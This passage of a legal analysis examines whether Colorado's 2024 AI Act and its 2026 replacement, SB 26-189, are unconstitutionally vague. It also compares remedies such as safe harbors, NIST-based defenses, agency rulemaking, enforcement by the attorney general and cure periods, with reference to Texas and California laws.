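| "Reasonable care", "reasonably foreseeable" | Settled: negligence law | How much testing is enough for a new kind of model |
| "Actual or perceived" race, religion and so on | Mostly settled: discrimination laws usually look at what the decision-maker believed | What it means for a model to perceive a trait |
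| "Substantial factor" | Settled by the Act's own definition | Little, although the definition is very broad |
| "Unlawful differential treatment or impact" | Borrowed from existing discrimination law | Which law applies to a customer's use |
| "High-level summaries", "general statement" | None | How much detail to give |
| "Credible report" | None beyond ordinary usage | How much evidence makes a report credible |
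| "Harmful or inappropriate uses" | None | Who decides what is inappropriate |
| "Increase diversity", "historical discrimination" | None | Which groups and which period count |

The Act's central duty was to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, so it combined a settled term with a borrowed one. That duty would probably survive a vagueness challenge under the lenient test.

The borrowed term takes some work to apply because discrimination law is not uniform. Federal law on genetic information in employment, for instance, does not allow disparate impact claims, while the main employment statute allows them for race and sex. A developer whose customers include hospitals, banks and employers has to know several bodies of law, which is expensive, but a lawyer can look up most of the answers. The word "unlawful" also means that if Congress or the courts had narrowed disparate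 impact, the Act's coverage would have narrowed automatically.

"Inappropriate" is harder to defend against a vagueness challenge than it looks. Developers had to disclose only the inappropriate uses they knew about, but that limit does little to help if the meaning of "inappropriate" is itself unclear. The Ninth Circuit found the same problem with "materially detrimental" in California's design code.

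*Cline* also makes the diversity exemption a bigger problem for Colorado. The dairies won because a vague exception to a clear prohibition invalidated the whole statute. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern about history in a 1989 case on racial preferences in city contracts, when it warned against relying on "inherently unmeasurable claims of past wrongs". xAI quotes that case in its equal protection count, but it would have done better to use both cases in its vagueness count.

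Colorado could plausibly have distinguished its diversity exemption from the exception in *Cline*. That exception left the basic crime uncertain because almost any price-fixer could claim to need a reasonable profit. Most developers would never have needed the diversity exemption, and a court could perhaps have removed it and kept the rest of the law.

### What the challengers can say in response

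The best answer to all these comparisons is that AI has too little history. Holmes defended the Sherman Act by pointing to "a great body of precedents" and familiar practice, but developers of large language models have little of either. Research on fairness is also unsettled. xAI cites papers that list dozens of ways to measure it, and these can conflict. For example, a model that selects men and women at the same rate may make more mistakes about one group than the other.

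However, the law does not have to wait until an industry has customs. If it did, tug owners could have avoided liability by agreeing not to buy radios. In the Wyndham case, the FTC had brought only four or five similar complaints before the first attack, and the court thought they helped to give notice. Some AI precedents also exist. xAI's complaint lists disparate impact cases over software for screening job applicants, tenants and insurance claims, and judges have let such claims go forward under existing statutes. The objection is therefore fairly weak for hiring tools, where the law of employment tests is decades old, but stronger for a chatbot that helps doctors summarize medical records, where there is much less to consult.

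Developers also say they cannot foresee everything their customers will do. xAI argues in its complaint that it would be liable no matter how unforeseeable the use was, but the duty it quotes elsewhere in that document covers only "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks. The company would also struggle to call hiring or lending unforeseeable when it describes both as uses of Grok.

The result is harder to foresee, because a selection ratio depends on the applicants and the customer's instructions as well as the model. The same model might produce a ratio of 0.9 at one company and 0.7 at another, and its developer might never see either set of data. This would have been a powerful objection if the Act had made developers guarantee a ratio. But the Act required only care, which a developer can show by testing the model on realistic applications, warning customers about what the tests show and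 telling them to check their own results.

Free speech is the most serious answer to this comparison, because it could lead courts to apply a stricter vagueness test. The Third Circuit was lenient with the FTC partly because data security did not involve a constitutional right. Its decision would help a state much less if a judge decided that training a model is protected expression. Nash and the negligence cases have the same limitation.

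Even so, an open term can be valid when it applies to speech. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to hold publishers liable for negligently printing false statements that damage a private person's reputation. A newspaper editor must therefore judge how much checking is reasonable before publishing. But without proof that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth, the person can recover only for actual injury and cannot collect punitive damages. Colorado's penalties were meant to punish and deter, and did not depend on anyone's losses. If xAI could show that the Act regulated its speech, it could accept that "reasonable care" is a clear enough standard for a newspaper and still argue that Colorado chose the wrong penalty for failing to meet it.

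## How precise should an AI law be, and which remedies work?

A law can be clear enough for the Constitution and still leave companies unsure about expensive decisions. Legislatures can respond by writing more precise duties, or they can keep an open-ended duty and add protection, such as a safe harbor, agency rules or time to fix a violation.

### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the usual starting point for deciding how precise a law should be. Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, says that lawmakers settle what a rule means before people act, while courts settle most of what a standard means afterwards. A rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the problem in advance, but a standard takes more work to use because every company has to predict what a court would decide. If thousands of companies face the same question, a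 rule is worth the extra work because it saves each of them from having to work out the answer. If the question rarely comes up, a standard usually takes less work overall.

Suppose a state wants AI developers to test hiring tools for bias. A rule costs $10 million to write and $20,000 per firm to follow. A standard costs $0.5 million to write, but each firm spends $60,000 on lawyers and engineers to work out what it requires. With 500 firms, the rule costs $20 million in total and the standard $30.5 million. The rule is cheaper with at least 238 firms.

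Now suppose new technology makes the rule obsolete twice, so the state has to write it three times. Even if the cost per firm stays the same, the total rises to $40 million and the standard is cheaper. That assumption favors the rule, since firms would probably have to redo some work each time. The standard might also get cheaper as court decisions accumulate and firms can look up the answers.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm that a badly designed rule fails to prevent. They also do not bear directly on whether a law is void for vagueness, because a standard can be expensive to follow and still give fair notice.

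California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, covers those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is precise enough for developers to calculate whether they have crossed it, so it gives fair notice and leaves officials little discretion. But it could become outdated quickly, because computing power is only a proxy for danger. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, and the law will not cover them. As chips get cheaper, more developers will cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

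The legislature anticipated this and told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though lawmakers would still have to adopt them. SB 53 also uses the number only to decide which developers it covers. The largest of these must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, a much more flexible requirement. This division makes sense because every developer needs to know whether the law applies to it, but the right safety measures differ between models and change over time.

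### Safe harbors

A safe harbor tells companies how to be sure they have met an open-ended duty. It improves fair notice only if its conditions are clearer than the duty.

Colorado's 2024 Act had two of the weaker forms. The first was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which depended on meeting the disclosure requirements. But those requirements included the "high-level summaries" and "general statement" that xAI called vague. A developer unsure how much to disclose would also have been unsure whether it had the presumption. Even if it did, the attorney general could try to rebut it.

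The second was an affirmative defense. According to a summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), a company had to follow a recognized risk management framework and take specified steps to find and correct violations. The final Act named the NIST AI RMF as one such framework. It gave the company the burden of proving that it had found the violation in one of the approved ways, such as adversarial testing, and had cured it.

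Texas's HB 149, which took effect in January 2026, has a more generous defense. A company that discovers a violation through testing or user feedback can avoid liability without following any framework. If it discovers the violation through an internal review, it must also substantially comply with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework.

This defense fits oddly with the rest of the Texas law, which bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Testing software doesn't usually show what a company intended, and a disparate impact is not enough to prove intent. The law also presumes that a defendant used reasonable care, although its main prohibitions depend on intent. Most of the law's clarity comes from the intent requirement, since a company should know what it was trying to do. But that requirement also means HB 149 does little about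 accidental discrimination, which was the main concern of Colorado's 2024 Act.

Safe harbors are less effective against arbitrary enforcement. A defendant can win a lawsuit with an affirmative defense, but the defense does not stop an attorney general from opening an investigation or targeting an opponent.

### The NIST framework as a legal benchmark

NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations of any size. The framework has four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility and set policies), "map" (identify the risks of a system in its setting), "measure" (test for those risks) and "manage" (decide what to do about them). Each function has a list of more specific outcomes, one of which is that the organization has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

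The framework sets no passing score and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A developer whose hiring model has a selection ratio of 0.7 could complete every step and still not know whether it may sell the model. This flexibility is useful in voluntary guidance, but it makes the framework a poor test of legal compliance. An attorney general could still argue that a company's testing was too superficial to count, so the original question of how much is enough would remain.

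The framework is more useful as evidence. A developer that has documented its tests and acted on the results can show a court that it took care, even without a formal defense. The FTC's guide served a similar purpose in the Wyndham case.

A revision can also change the conditions of the defense without any vote in the state legislature. Colorado's 2024 defense referred to the latest version of the NIST framework, and the Texas defense refers to the most recent version of the generative AI guidance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law addresses the timing problem by giving companies a year to adapt when NIST revises the framework they follow.

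Some lawyers object that a state gives away its lawmaking power when it adopts a standard that others can rewrite. State courts generally let legislatures adopt an existing document, but some have refused to let them adopt future versions in advance. The objection is weaker when the standard provides a defense than when it imposes a duty, since a company can ignore a standard that only provides a defense and still comply with the law. A state can avoid the problem by naming a dated version. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft, does this for web accessibility by citing version 2.2 of an industry standard, dated December 12, 2024. A dated reference is clear, but the state will have to update it.

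### What Colorado's new law changed

Colorado no longer has a NIST-based defense. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as enacted, does not mention NIST or any other risk management framework and contains no presumption of reasonable care. The legislature removed the duty of care to which the defense and the presumption applied, and replaced it mostly with disclosure and review requirements.

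| In the 2024 Act | In SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| "Reasonable care" against "algorithmic discrimination" | Removed; existing discrimination law still applies |
| "Substantial factor" | Replaced by "materially influence" |
| "High-level summaries" of training data | Replaced by a description of the "categories of data" |
| "General statement" of uses, including known "harmful or inappropriate uses" | Kept |
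| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Removed |
| Exemption to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" | Removed |
| Presumption of reasonable care and NIST-based defense | Removed |

The new law removes the diversity exemption, which was xAI's best target, and the "reasonable care" standard, which was a weaker one. A developer can still be liable under existing state law if its system contributes to unlawful discrimination, but only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Courts must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault.

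Deployers must notify people before using a covered system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the system's role in it. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law doesn't define that phrase, but it does define "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". It may be hard to prove that a reviewer who almost always agrees with the software is defaulting to it, but under the distinction in Williams, that is mainly a problem of proof rather than vagueness.

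The central term, "materially influence", means that the system's output is a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a trivial one) in the decision and affects the outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, complains that the term is uncertain. It also objects to its breadth, because the threshold is much lower than California's, which covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The uncertainty is the more serious problem, because an employer might not know whether a score that its manager glanced at was trivial.

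### Can agency rules supply the missing detail?

Rulemaking is probably the best remedy for vagueness because it can address both tests. Rules can define a law's terms for companies and limit the discretion of the officials who enforce it. Under Hoffman Estates, a federal court must consider a narrowing interpretation that a state court or enforcement agency offers, so good rules can save a law whose text might be too vague on its own.

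SB 26-189 ordered the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, and allowed him to clarify the term "materially influence". Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for this work for the fiscal year, based on less than half of one employee's time. That is far below the $10 million in the invented example, but it excludes what companies and advocacy groups spent on studying and commenting on the drafts.

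The draft rules that the Colorado Department of Law filed on August 11 give many examples. A bank that closes someone's account may not give its "internal standards or policies" as the reason, but it may cite the customer's credit score and length of employment. The draft also makes "harmful or inappropriate uses" less vague by requiring developers to list the types of decisions their system is unsuitable for. The draft's longer set of examples by industry is of limited use because these are "not intended to serve as the basis for Deployer decisions", so a company that follows one may still be wrong.

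The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two options for "materially influence". Under the first, an output was trivial only if it had a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact". Under the second, it could also count as trivial if other evidence "played a significantly larger role". Suppose a manager reads an AI score, interviews the applicant for two hours and relies mainly on the interview. The first option would probably cover the decision, but the second might not. The second also defined a trivial factor as one that is not a "substantial factor", which brought back a phrase xAI had attacked in the 2024 Act.

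Both options presumed that an output mattered if it was about the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. This presumption is easier to apply than the definition. If a manager saw an applicant's low score and rejected the applicant, the employer can assume that the law applies unless the employer has evidence that the score played little part.

The department chose the second option in an interim draft on October 6. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed that choice but criticized the presumption for covering a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion independently. That is a reasonable complaint about the law's scope. Crenshaw also opposed a requirement to name sources of personal data and asked for categories instead. A list of names is about as clear as a legal duty can be, so here businesses wanted a less precise rule because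 the precise one was expensive to follow.

At the October 26 hearing, business groups complained about conflicts with existing laws and the short time for compliance, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC also testified and joined two other consumer groups in asking for stronger rules. Colorado does not appear to have adopted final rules by late November. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan described California's rules on automated decisions as final but explained Colorado's threshold by quoting the statute.

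Companies may therefore get their instructions only days before the duties begin, or afterwards. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* suggests that the law takes effect only if the attorney general finishes the rules by January 1. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it takes effect that day unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. The enacted text contains neither condition. The court order in xAI's case pauses enforcement but does not change when the duties start.

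If the state penalized a company for conduct that only a later rule made clearly illegal, the company could rely on Fox, where the agency announced its policy too late. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. A shorter delay would also solve the notice problem, as long as no duty took effect before the rule explaining it.

### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

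Colorado and Texas leave enforcement of their AI laws to their attorneys general. This prevents many private suits in which different judges read the same phrase differently, and it gives companies one office to ask for guidance. But it doesn't make the laws any clearer, and in Colorado it covers only the new duties. People there can still sue under existing discrimination law.

An office with exclusive power to enforce a law can apply it more consistently than hundreds of plaintiffs' lawyers, but it also has more power to single out an opponent. xAI used the second point to argue against the 2024 Act. Clear criteria for choosing cases would be the most useful safeguard against arbitrary enforcement, but exclusive enforcement does not provide them.

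Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies come into compliance. Crenshaw points out that the promise doesn't bind future decisions and that the office has not defined the phrase. Weiser will also leave office in January.

Courts give such promises little weight. In United States v. Stevens (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty. The government had said it would apply the ban only to extreme cruelty, but the Court refused to uphold the law "merely because the Government promised to use it responsibly". Stevens was a free speech case about a law that covered too much, so it does not settle how a court would treat a vague business regulation. Its reasoning still applies to a law without standards, because an official who promises restraint can later change course. If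 Colorado wants courts to give its promise weight, it should write the promise into the rules, as Crenshaw suggests.

### Time to fix a violation

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, SB 26-189 requires him to send the company a notice of violation before suing, and the company then has 60 days to fix the problem. This helps with fair notice even if the original duty was unclear. A developer that did not know how much detail a "general statement" needed would learn what the state found missing and could add it without paying a penalty.

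A cure period works best for correcting documents and worst for harm that has already happened. A deployer can rewrite a bad explanation in 60 days, but it may not be able to give a rejected applicant a job that someone else has taken. A cure period also does little for a company that needs to know what the law requires before it designs a product.

The attorney general has much discretion over who gets this chance. He decides whether a cure is possible, and he can skip the notice if he can show that the company violated the law "knowingly" or "repeatedly". SB 26-189 does not define "repeatedly", which could mean two isolated errors in a million decisions or a fault that the company refused to correct. Crenshaw asks for a rule limiting the term to systemic or uncorrected violations, which would help with both vagueness tests.

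The design code ruling in NetChoice v. Bonta leaves open whether a cure period can save a vague law. California's Act gave businesses 90 days to fix violations if they substantially complied with its impact assessment requirements. But the Ninth Circuit had already blocked those requirements and the cure period in 2024, so the 2026 panel was considering a law without one. A court could find that a working cure period makes an unclear duty less unfair. It would have less reason to excuse a term like "materially detrimental", because a notice from the attorney general would show only what he thought the term meant.

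Colorado's law also contains a modest check on favoritism. Starting in January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year the number of cases filed against developers and deployers, the number of cure periods offered, and the number of cure periods that companies failed to meet. These figures could show that the office rarely offers anyone a cure period, though they would not identify a political motive. The subsection that contains both the reporting duty and the cure period expires on January 1, 2030.
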